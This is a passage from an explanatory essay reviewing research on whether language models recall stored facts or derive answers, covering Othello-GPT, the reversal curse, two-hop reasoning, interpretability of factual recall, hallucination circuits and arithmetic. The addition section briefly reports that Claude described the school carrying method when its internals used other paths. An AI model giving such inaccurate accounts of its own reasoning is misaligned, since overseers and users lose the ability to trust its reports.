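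The network may not always need the full board to identify legal moves, either. Nanda and colleagues found that from about halfway through the game, it sometimes identified them before the layer where the full board became readable, and did so more often towards the end. As the board fills up, each remaining empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler rule may be enough.

A partial or inconsistent world model can work well in ordinary games and still fail when an opponent looks for its weaknesses. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tested 24 chess models against five programs that tried to lead them into illegal moves. Against most of the models, at least one program succeeded almost every time. A very low error rate on typical games is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the rules completely.

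### From small worlds to human text

Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on random Othello games, is a good counterexample to the premise behind the strong claim, because it learned to track flips from lists of moves alone. But one counterexample does not establish how often a chatbot does anything similar. Human text, unlike Othello games, is not generated by a single short set of rules. Chatbots do have some advantages, since text often states laws outright and a chatbot can write out intermediate steps, whereas Othello-GPT must choose each move in one pass.

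Other studies have made the experiments a little more like ordinary language modelling. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested several language models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello and reported more direct evidence that such models learn the board. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained single networks on games played under more than one version of the rules. Linear probes could still read the board for each version, though less accurately than in networks trained on only one.

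Vafa and colleagues also tested three reasoning models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 recorded positions of a planet and the strength of the force at 10 of them, and asked for its strength at the rest. Most of the answers were poor, although Newton's law was certainly in the training data of all three models. But the prompt called the values "outcomes" without saying they were forces, so the models had to recognise that the law applied. The test also covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models have appeared since.

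Probes are harder to interpret in models trained on human text, because the words themselves contain much of the information. Earlier researchers had used linear probes to read the locations of places from the language model Llama-2. Garg found that the spelling of a place's name predicts its location on a world map with an R² of 0.61, compared with 0.91 for the probe on the largest Llama-2 model, so most of the remaining information must come from the model. For places in New York City, spelling alone gives 0.33 and the probe 0.36, a difference too small to show that the model has a map of the city.

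## Experiments with invented facts and tasks

Researchers can also control the training data in experiments with ordinary sentences. They write about invented people or rules, train a model on that text, and ask questions whose answers can be derived from the text but never appear in it. Most of the invented facts are arbitrary, such as a fictional person's birthday. If a model can recite the birthday but can't say whether it falls in an even month, it has the information it needs but fails to derive the answer.

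### When a model can use a stored fact

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work in six sentences. One biography begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." They trained small transformers on these biographies, fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half the people, and asked the same questions about the other half.

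With one biography per person, the models memorised the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions. They did best on birth dates, at 33%, which always came straight after the name. A larger model that had read every biography 1,350 times still failed. Variety in the text helped far more:

| Biographies in the training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One per person | 9.7% |
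| Five per person, worded differently | 41% |
| One per person, with its sentences shuffled five ways | 70% |
| Five per person, worded differently and shuffled | 96.6% |

Probes of the models' internal activity suggest why. After training on one biography per person, a probe applied just after the person's name could identify the employer only about 2% of the time. The employer became identifiable only just before the model had to write it. The model had apparently learned something like "a person born on October 2, 1996 who studied communications at MIT works for Meta", without linking Meta to Anya. A question that gives only her name supplies none of those cues. After training on five varied biographies per person, a probe applied just after the name could identify all six facts almost perfectly.

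Other kinds of training text also helped. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half the people into the original training, accuracy on the other half reached 86.6%, even when each person had only one biography. Giving some people varied biographies also improved answers about people who had only one, so the models had learned a way of storing facts that carried over between people.

The weak claim therefore needs refining. Training data can be thin because a fact appears rarely, which the singleton rate measures, or because it always appears in the same words.

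### How many facts fit

Later in the series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) found that a model can store at most about 2 bits per weight when each fact appears 1,000 times in training. An invented birthday was one of 67,200 possible dates, so storing it takes about 16 bits, or the capacity of eight weights. A model with 7 billion weights could store about 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined.

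Rare facts are harder to store, so a large model can fail to store a fact even when it has room for it. When each fact appeared 100 times in training, capacity fell to about 1 bit per weight. When seven eighths of the training text was junk, capacity for useful facts that appeared 100 times fell by a further factor of 20. Marking the useful text with a special token, much as a web address marks a page from Wikipedia, reduced this loss to a factor of 2.

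Other estimates differ somewhat. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a 2025 figure of about 3.6 bits per weight. It also cites another study, which estimated that memorising every fact in the public database Wikidata would take a trillion weights and 100 passes through the data.

### Simple operations on stored facts

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) then tested whether models could use facts as well as repeat them. They started with a model that could state nearly everyone's birth date and subject. They gave each of the 100 subjects an arbitrary "luckiness" score from 0 to 99, fine-tuned the model on questions about 50,000 people, and tested it on the other 50,000. In some tests the model had to answer immediately, and in others it first wrote down the relevant month or subject.

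| Question | Guessing | Answering at once | Writing the fact first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was this person born in an even month? | 50% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Was this person born in a later month than that one? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Did this person study a luckier subject than that one? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| By how many points do their subjects differ? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

The model had learned the luckiness scores, since it used them correctly once it had written the two subjects. It had also learned the subjects, but it could not look them up and compare them in one pass. A larger model was barely above chance on this comparison even after 2.5 million training examples. The question about even months was easier, but the model still needed 10,000 examples to reach 76%, although the rule covers only twelve cases. Training with written steps did not teach the model to answer well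 without them.

A model that could give a person's full birth date often failed when asked for only the year, because the training text always gave the month and day first.

Allen-Zhu and Li saw similar failures in GPT-4, which could state the birth dates of the real people in their test 99% of the time. When it had to say which of two people born between 1900 and 1950 was older, without writing out any steps, it was right 71.1% of the time. This fell to 52.3%, close to chance, for people born between 1900 and 1910, although those dates are also closer together. But when two small numbers were given in the prompt, GPT-4 could say whether their sum was odd or even without first writing the sum.

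### The reversal curse

A model that has learned that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer has enough information to say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that models often fail to make this step. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*, with 30 paraphrases of each. Some facts always gave the name first and others always gave the description first. They then asked questions in both orders:

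| Order in the training text | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When a question reversed the training order, the model gave the correct name no more probability than a random one. Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given one of those parents, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. This result is less certain because they could not inspect GPT-4's training text. Allen-Zhu and Li independently found near-zero accuracy in models trained from scratch, even when they gave the model everything in a person's biography and asked only for the first name.

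The models could easily answer the reversed question when the original sentence was in the prompt. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) attributes the failure to the direction of training. A sentence of the form "A is B" trains the model to predict B after A, but doesn't directly train it to predict A after B.

Berglund and colleagues tried larger models, more paraphrases, and extra examples of other facts in both orders, but none of these helped. Researchers have since found several remedies. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping the word order within names and some other phrases, and got far better results on reversed questions.

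Another remedy is to hide part of a sentence and train the model to restore it from the words on both sides. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested this with facts about invented celebrities such as Daphne Barrington. Accuracy on reversed questions rose from near zero to 45% for Gemma-3 4B, a typical chatbot-type model, and reached 86% for BERT-Large, an older model designed for this kind of training. Accuracy was zero when training never hid the name that the reversed question asks for. Inside the networks, a fact and its reverse had very different representations, and the researchers found no consistent step from one to the other using linear probes. They conclude that the models probably store two separate entries, though the probes could have missed a more complicated link.

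Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, came closer to getting a model to derive the reverse. They added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which contain no information about whom Alice married. Given a husband's name, a model with a billion weights that had learned only who each woman's husband was could then name the wife in up to 50% of cases, compared with almost none before. Their proof that this works in a one-layer transformer assumes that the model already represents "husband" and "wife" as exact opposites, so the model must already represent how the two relations are connected, and the added sentences help it use that connection.

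Developers can also include a fact's consequences in the training data. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) found that models can generalise better from facts in the prompt than from those learned in fine-tuning. The difference narrowed when the training data included inferences that the model had drawn from a prompt.

The reversal curse therefore results from how developers train models, not from curve fitting itself. It still gives the strong claim some support, because most remedies supply the missing direction without teaching the model to derive it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* suggests that the remaining failures in deployed models may be largely failures of recall.

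### Combining two facts

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested whether language models can combine two stored facts, as the question about the birthday of Chopin's father requires. In their invented world, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 such pairs of facts, with the two facts in each pair in separate documents. For 450 pairs, the training data also included combined questions, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", answered both with and without written reasoning steps. They tested the models on the other 243 pairs.

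The models recalled the individual facts perfectly. They also answered the combined questions well if they first wrote that Russ is married to Hay. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

One possible cause is that a transformer's layers run in a fixed order. If the layer that stores Hay's birthplace comes before the one that stores Russ's spouse, the model identifies Hay too late to retrieve the birthplace. But if facts were spread randomly over the layers, about half the pairs would be in a workable order, and the models would answer about half the questions correctly. When Balesni and colleagues forced Llama to store the first fact of each pair in earlier layers than the second, its direct answers stayed near chance. Training it to represent Hay internally while it processed the question did not help either.

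They suspect that the model represents Hay differently when "Hay" is the answer to a question than when it is the subject of one. Writing the name down would solve this, because the model then reads "Hay" as it would in any other question.

In other conditions, models did combine facts without writing out their reasoning. Llama 3 8B answered some of the questions when both facts were in the prompt, and some when both had appeared in the same training document. The second case may not involve combining facts, since training on a document that contains both names can link Russ directly to Showing.

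Pairing an invented fact with a real one produced a clearer success. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama that an invented person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, likes the programming language Scala best, then asked about the history of her favorite language. No training document could have connected her to Scala's release year. Over 17 sets of invented facts, the model immediately answered about 20% of such questions correctly, well above chance. It knew the real facts only about 65% of the time, so it succeeded in roughly a third of the cases where it could have. The researchers could not explain why including one real fact makes such a difference.

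Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that even combining two facts in the prompt can be difficult for language models. He trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights on one or two trillion tokens of web text. The prompt gave the birth years of three people, then stated that each of three others was born in the same year as one of them. The model had to complete a sentence with the birth year of one of these others. Guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time, and almost every model scored within five percentage points of that. Only the transformers with 8 billion weights did better, at about 50%, and they lost most of this advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. When a similar prompt stated the year directly, all the models were right at least 99% of the time.

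These were base models, whereas the Llama model that did better in the experiment by Balesni and colleagues had been pretrained for much longer and then post-trained. Allen-Zhu expects that larger models may well learn to combine two facts. He recommends adding simple two-step examples early in pretraining, because the skill may be hard to teach once a model has acquired most of its knowledge.

### What training can infer

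Very long training can produce the missing procedure, a kind of delayed learning that researchers call "grokking". The small transformer trained on modular addition also showed it. Wang and colleagues (2024) found that transformers can learn to combine two stored facts in this way, without written steps. But Balesni and colleagues point out that the procedure failed on examples unlike those in training. The models were also small, and each example was only three tokens long. The result depended on the ratio of combined facts to single facts in the training data, and ordinary text may not have a suitable ratio.

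A model can also draw a conclusion from many separate documents during training. Ma and colleagues call this out-of-context reasoning because the facts behind the conclusion are not in the prompt. In their example, a model trained on the facts that one person lives in Japan and speaks Japanese, and that Mike lives in Japan, should be able to say that Mike speaks Japanese.

In a more demanding test, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on statements of the distance between known cities and a city identified only by a code. One distance only places the hidden city on a circle, but several together can identify it. For example, Paris is the only major city about 340 km from London, 880 km from Berlin and 1,050 km from Madrid. The model could name the hidden city without writing any steps, and could answer other questions about it, but this ability was unreliable, especially in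 smaller models.

Differences in the training data may explain why this model made the inference while the other failed to connect Russ to Showing. A model that represents the code as Paris can predict all the distances better, because it has already learned roughly how far Paris is from other cities, so training reinforces the inference. Connecting Russ to Showing does not make it any easier to predict that Russ is married to Hay, or that Hay was born in Showing. If this explanation is right, training leads a model to infer something when the inference helps predict the training text, but the model may not infer other consequences of the same facts until somebody asks about them and it can write out the steps.

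### Chain of thought on unfamiliar tasks

In most of these experiments, success depended on written steps, but the models had usually practised the same kind of steps in training. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested what happens when the steps are unfamiliar. They trained models from scratch to perform two operations on strings of letters. One replaces every letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each task applies two operations in a row, and the model must write the intermediate string before the answer.

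The models scored 100% on new strings when they had been trained on the same pair of operations. In one test, the training data included every pair except replacing the letters twice, which should turn APPLE into NCCYR and then back into APPLE. The models produced the correct intermediate string every time, but the correct final answer only 0.01% of the time. They tended to apply the most similar pair from training, replacing the letters and then moving the first one to the end, which gives CCYRN. When the test included an operation missing from the training data, they got every answer wrong.

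Models could also reach a correct answer through the wrong steps. The two operations give the same result in either order, so a model trained on only one order answered correctly for the other but produced the wrong intermediate string. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, often adding or dropping letters to make four. Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain of thought reproduces patterns from the training data and breaks down when a task differs even moderately from that data.

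They support this with a theorem. If B is the largest possible loss and Δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the test tasks differ from the training tasks, the expected loss on the test is at most the training loss plus 2BΔ and a small allowance for chance. If every test task is new, Δ is 1 and this limit is above 2B, which is uninformative because the loss can never be more than B. The theorem is then compatible with total failure, and also with perfect success by a model that has learned the rule.

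The failure on a new pair of familiar operations is evidence against these models, because their training included letter replacement as both the first and the second step. But they trained on only three pairs, and a model can memorise three two-step procedures about as easily as it can learn two operations and a general way of chaining them, so the training data did little to favour the general method. Lampinen and colleagues' agent, which trained on many different causal systems, did handle a combination left out of its training.

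Zhao and colleagues also found that models quickly learned an unfamiliar pair when about 15 in every 100,000 fine-tuning examples demonstrated it. They take this as further evidence that models depend on similar examples. The result also suggests that the models already had most of what they needed, since memorising individual strings from so few examples could not have taught them the task.

The models trained from scratch had between 62,000 and 3 billion weights, and size made little difference to the pattern. Zhao and colleagues saw similar trends after fine-tuning two larger models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, on the letter tasks. The fine-tuning results are better evidence about language models in general, but training on a few rigid procedures may teach a model to imitate them even if it could reason more flexibly before. The orbit experiments showed that a fine-tuned network's answers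 can understate what the original network contained.

The training data of large chatbots also includes a huge variety of written procedures, so a task that is new to a small model may be a minor variation on one that a large chatbot was trained on. Zhao and colleagues accept that they can't measure how much a question differs from a commercial model's training data, because developers do not publish that data.

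## What is found inside trained models

A correct answer looks the same whether a model recalled it or worked it out. Researchers can try to tell the two apart by looking inside the network for the steps between question and answer, then changing one of those steps to see whether the answer changes. They have used this approach to study recalled facts, hallucinations and addition.

### How a model recalls a fact

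Each layer of a transformer has attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each token separately. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) investigated where a GPT model stores facts, such as the one it needs to complete "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". The researchers garbled the input, then restored the model's original internal activity one place at a time to see where this brought back the answer. The results pointed to MLPs in the middle layers. When the researchers rewrote a fact by changing the weights of one such MLP, the new version also appeared in answers to differently worded questions.

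Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how stored information reaches the answer. They describe three steps, which for "Beats Music is owned by" are:

1. In the early layers, MLPs add many facts about Beats Music to the representation of the last token of its name.
2. Information from "is owned by" moves to the final token, "by", where the model must predict the next word.
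3. In the upper layers, attention heads at "by" extract the owner, Apple, from the representation of Beats Music.

They supported this by disabling parts of two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, while each answered about 1,200 questions it normally got right. When they stopped the final token from attending to the subject's name in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35–45%. That effect was mainly in earlier layers, so information about the relation reaches the final token before information about the subject.

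Geva and colleagues also converted the representation of each name into a ranking of words. For Iron Man, the top words included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 words also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Switching off the MLPs in ten early layers of GPT-2 reduced this share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%. The correct answer ranked about 1,000th on average before an attention head moved it to first place, so the heads were selecting one fact from many.

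In these steps, the model retrieves a stored association, consistent with the weak claim, without working out why Apple owns Beats Music. It has few other ways to produce a fact like this one.

Later work has complicated this account. Even in GPT-2, attention extracted the answer in only 68% of cases, and some attention heads themselves stored links between subjects and answers. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that models based on Qwen recall facts mainly through attention in the early layers, with MLPs less important. Many facts, such as who is president of a country, also change over time. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) found that four open models use a date in two ways at once, adjusting the subject's representation to fit the year and reading the year directly at the final token.

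Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested which layers a model needs to complete "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They replaced the activity in some layers with activity from the same sentence about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it did not need those layers. For most facts, a few layers with gaps between them were enough, and another set usually worked too.

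Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit can succeed by changing any step needed to retrieve a fact, so a successful edit does not prove that the model stores the fact where the edit was made. This may explain why Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the best place to edit a fact is often not where tracing methods locate it.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. A single neuron in a language model often responds to many unrelated things, so they trained a replacement network whose units, called features, respond more selectively. One group of features might respond to text about Texas. They then mapped which features activate which others as the model answers a prompt.

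Claude completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the map, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while the word "capital" activates features that favour naming a capital city. Together these activate features for saying "Austin". The map also shows a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

The researchers tested the map by changing the activity of Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it gave answers that were not capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a version of the prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still contained "Dallas".

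A memorised link between Dallas and Austin cannot explain that answer. Claude must have a step that finds a state's capital and works for more than one state. Each capital is still a stored fact, but Claude derives the answer by combining two stored facts. The test does not show that Claude could do this with unfamiliar facts. Dallas, Texas and Austin often appear together in text, whereas Balesni and colleagues' models failed to combine invented facts learned from separate documents.

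A medical example comes closer to causal derivation. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe abdominal pain, a headache, high blood pressure and mildly abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom to check for. Claude suggested visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt did not name it. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them, Claude instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder disorder. So Claude went from the symptoms to a likely cause, and from that cause to another symptom. Each link could still be a stored association, since medical textbooks list the symptoms of preeclampsia.

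These examples show what the model can do, but not how often it does it. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose to present the successes. The replacement network only approximates the original. It also copies the original's attention patterns without explaining them, so the method cannot show why a head attends to one word rather than another. Some of the interventions had to make features much more active than they normally are.

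Researchers have begun to automate the search. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) used a language model to label and rate attribution graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets. The researchers reviewed the ten highest-rated graphs and found two interesting. In one, a small model continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water. The low yield may be due as much to the rating system as to the model.

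### Familiar names and wrong answers

Similar methods can help explain why a model guesses when it could abstain. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found features in Google's Gemma 2 models that distinguish names the model can recall facts about from names it can't. One feature responded to known names such as Michael Jordan and *12 Angry Men*, and another responded to unknown ones such as the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and the non-existent film *20 Angry Men*.

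The researchers then asked the smaller chat model 100 questions about people, films, songs and cities unfamiliar to it. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline to answer almost every time, while removing that feature's influence from the weights made it decline much less often than normal. Strengthening the known-name feature made it invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a made-up basketball player.

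Ferrando and colleagues had found these features in the base model, before any post-training. So pretraining had produced a signal for unfamiliar names, and post-training seems to have connected it to replies such as "I don't know". The unknown-name feature also reduces later heads' attention to the name, which interferes with the last step of recall.

Lindsey and colleagues found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead to a refusal are active by default whenever a user asks a question. If the question is about Michael Jordan's sport, features for known people and known answers suppress them, and Claude answers "Basketball". If it is about the unfamiliar name Michael Batkin, nothing suppresses them and Claude apologises that it can't find a record of him. When the researchers activated the known-answer features, Claude named a seemingly random sport for Batkin.

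The mechanism can also fail without interference. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Apparently because his name was familiar, some of the known-answer features were active, and they weakened the refusal. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Claude declined to answer.

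In this hallucination, Claude produced a plausible guess from the right field, much as the interpolation account would predict, and failed to recognise that it was guessing. Recognising the guess would prevent the false statement even if the model could not name one of Karpathy's papers. A similar misfire might explain why DeLong's chatbot invented titles for an author whose name it may have recognised, although nobody has examined that case. But the circuit is only part of the explanation, since activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make Claude refuse the question about Michael Jordan.

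*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures the balance between answering and abstaining in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion weights. It takes the score of the token most likely to begin an answer and subtracts the score of the token most likely to begin a reply such as "I don't know". The result was positive, meaning the model was about to answer, for 27% of questions that had no answer or whose answer was missing from the text supplied.

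In all ten models, a small share of the components, typically about 5%, controlled the balance between answering and abstaining. The components that promoted answering mostly acted in earlier layers, while those that promoted abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the result. Even when the researchers made the abstaining components 1,000 times stronger, the models still answered some unanswerable questions.

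The researchers then trained a small program to read these components and decide whether the model should answer. Its decisions were right 81% of the time, about 12 percentage points more often than those made by the models' own balance. It also cut wrongful abstentions from 32% to about 13%, so the improvement did not come from abstaining more often on everything. But for answerable questions, the study checked only whether the model tried to answer, not whether the answer was right. Most of the critics' examples are wrong answers to answerable questions.

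Signals of those errors exist too, but they are weaker. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones. Given one wrong and one right answer picked at random, the feature ranks them correctly about 73% of the time (an AUROC of 0.73), compared with 50% for guessing. Much of the same information may be available without looking inside the model. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) built an error detector from a model's outputs. Adding the model's internal activity raised the detector's AUROC by only about 0.004 for open-ended answers and 0.039 for multiple-choice ones.

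### How models add

Addition is a good test of the strong claim because the rule is known and a model can't have memorised every sum. In *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet says language models add correctly about 70% of the time when they don't use a calculator. He argues that a network is a chain of smooth geometric transformations, which are poorly suited to step-by-step ideas such as place value and carrying.

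Small networks trained on modular addition are a counterexample to the general form of this argument. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* that one such network had learned an exact trigonometric method. The network represents each number as an angle and adds the angles.

On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°. To add 8 and 7, the method turns them into the angles 240° and 210°. The network can store the sine and cosine of each angle and combine them with a standard identity:

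cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

Here the cosine is 0.433 − 0.433 = 0, and the matching identity for the sine gives 1. The only angle with a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 is 90°, which is 3 o'clock, the correct answer. To choose an answer, the method scores each possible hour by the cosine of the difference between its angle and 90°. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours, 2 and 4, score almost as high, at 0.87, so the network uses several clocks that turn at different speeds. On a clock where each hour is 150°, 3 again scores 1, but 2 and 4 score −0.87. Adding the two scores gives 2 for the right answer and 0 for its neighbours.

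Rotation is a smooth geometric transformation, yet it gives exact answers to modular addition, a problem about whole numbers. But modular addition doesn't require carrying between columns, and an ordinary language model trains on far more varied material. Multiplication seems harder to learn. The University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful LLMs learn multiplication?* describes a specially trained model that also used wave-like codes for digits. It stored the products of pairs of digits and retrieved them when needed. A model trained in the standard way did not develop this structure.

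Large language models seem to add by less tidy methods, which *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) calls a "bag of heuristics". According to the summary of that work in *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), a sum activates several independent and flawed mechanisms, each of which makes the right answer more likely. The finding comes mainly from Llama models and covers short sums that the model answers in a single pass.

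Lindsey and colleagues found two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku when it added 36 and 59:

| Path | What it combines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rough size | A number near 36 and a number near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | A number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, so the paths together give the right answer. The rough path looks a lot like interpolation. The last-digit path uses a memorised table of single-digit sums, as people do, and the table applies to any numbers with those last digits. The combined method is exact as long as the rough estimate is off by less than 5. But when asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1, so a model's description of its own method is not good evidence of how it found an answer.

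Claude uses the same last-digit features outside arithmetic questions. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Claude predicted the year 1995. The journal's volumes count up from 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Claude was partly calculating the publication year, even though it looks like a fact that a model has to memorise.

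In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent wrote a procedure for addition directly into the weights of two small Qwen models. In each of ten sessions, the modified model correctly answered all 3,000 test sums, which had numbers of up to 30 digits, although the agent could only practise on numbers of up to 12 digits. A model fine-tuned on the same practice material did worse as the numbers grew longer.

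So a transformer can represent place value and carrying, within limits, but learning them from examples is harder. The written procedures can fail when five to eight neighbouring columns each add up to 9, because a carry may then have to pass through all of them. The chance that five given neighbouring columns all add up to 9 is only about one in 100,000, so random tests hardly ever reveal the problem.

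### How accurate addition has become

Bie and colleagues gave several commercial models 10,000 sums each, with numbers of 1 to 100 digits, and told them to give only the answer. Every model that did not run code became less accurate as the numbers grew longer. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 88% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 63% by GPT-5 and 92% by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

One kind of error was misalignment, in which the model shifts one number sideways before adding. For 555,555 + 123,456, it might begin to write the answer to 5,555,550 + 123,456. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Its tokens hold up to three digits, so other lengths leave a shorter token at the end. The other kind was a wrong carry where a column adds up to 9 or 10, on either side of the point where a carry is needed. A model that writes its answer from left to right has to account for each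 carry before it writes the column that produces it. If it estimates the carry from the rough size of the numbers, we would expect it to fail on these borderline columns.

Carry errors were roughly independent. If a model gets each borderline column wrong with probability p, its chance of getting all n right is therefore about (1 − p)ⁿ. A sum of two 100-digit numbers has about 20 borderline columns, so a 1% error rate on each would give about an 82% chance of a correct answer. A person who knew the right procedure but sometimes slipped would also do worse on longer sums, so falling accuracy alone does not show that a model lacks a procedure. The concentration of errors in borderline columns is better evidence that the model is estimating.

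Other tests also suggest that models depend on familiar patterns. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested three versions of a model from different stages of post-training. All three got 97–100% of sums right when a carry passed through every column, but only 66–74% when the digits looked as if they would produce a long chain of carries but did not. A model that followed the school method should do at least as well on the misleading sums. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* (2025) found that giving models the explicit rules often made them less accurate. Fine-tuning on ordinary sums also helped little when symbols replaced the digits.

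Chollet's figure of 70% is badly out of date for the strongest models. *Sketchpad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol correctly answered 217 of 220 problems, which were sums of numbers with 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. Its three errors were on sums of numbers with 300 or 1,000 digits. The test did not examine how the model found its answers.

*Sketchpad* also describes a way to guarantee exact answers. A small model works through a calculation one step at a time, and each step depends only on a small part of the work, such as 5 + 6 with no carry coming in. Column addition has 200 possible steps, one for each pair of digits with and without a carry. If the model gets all of them right, and nothing else affects its answers, it can add numbers of any length. The system answered all 220 problems correctly. The small model may have memorised the answer to each step,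 but the whole system derives sums that nobody has written down.

### Tracing answers to training documents

Researchers can also look for the training documents that made an answer more likely. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) uses influence functions to do this for two models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. These functions estimate how much an answer's probability would change if a given document had counted for more in training. The idea is related to Domingos's formula, which also measures how each training example affected the output.

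For factual questions, the models relied on mostly different documents for each question, and the most influential ones often contained the answer. For simple mathematical problems, such as finding the slope of a line through two points, many of the influential documents showed how to solve that type of problem, with a formula or a piece of code. The same document tended to influence the answers to many questions of the same type. The influential documents for these problems usually did not contain the answer or the intermediate results.

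Ruis and colleagues could search only 2.5 billion tokens of the training data, so documents with the mathematical answers may have been in the part they did not search. But they found the answers to many factual questions in the same sample, which makes it less likely that they missed the mathematical ones. Influence functions are approximations, and they do not show what the model computes when it answers.

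The results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models look up every answer. They fit better with Chollet's own view that a model stores programs as well as facts and can apply them to new inputs. He would add that the model had to find the program in its training data. Most people learn to calculate a slope in the same way, and they can still work out the slope of a line they have never seen.

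## How well deployed models recall facts

A language model cannot derive where the band Oasis played their first concert. It must have stored the answer, the Boardwalk club, and must retrieve it when asked. Either step can fail, and a wrong answer does not show which one did. In 2023, Kandpal et al. and Mallen et al. both reported that language models do badly on rare facts, and researchers usually concluded that the models lacked the capacity to store them. Newer evidence suggests that the strongest models have stored most such facts, at least those in Wikipedia, but often fail to retrieve them.

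### Stored facts and recalled facts

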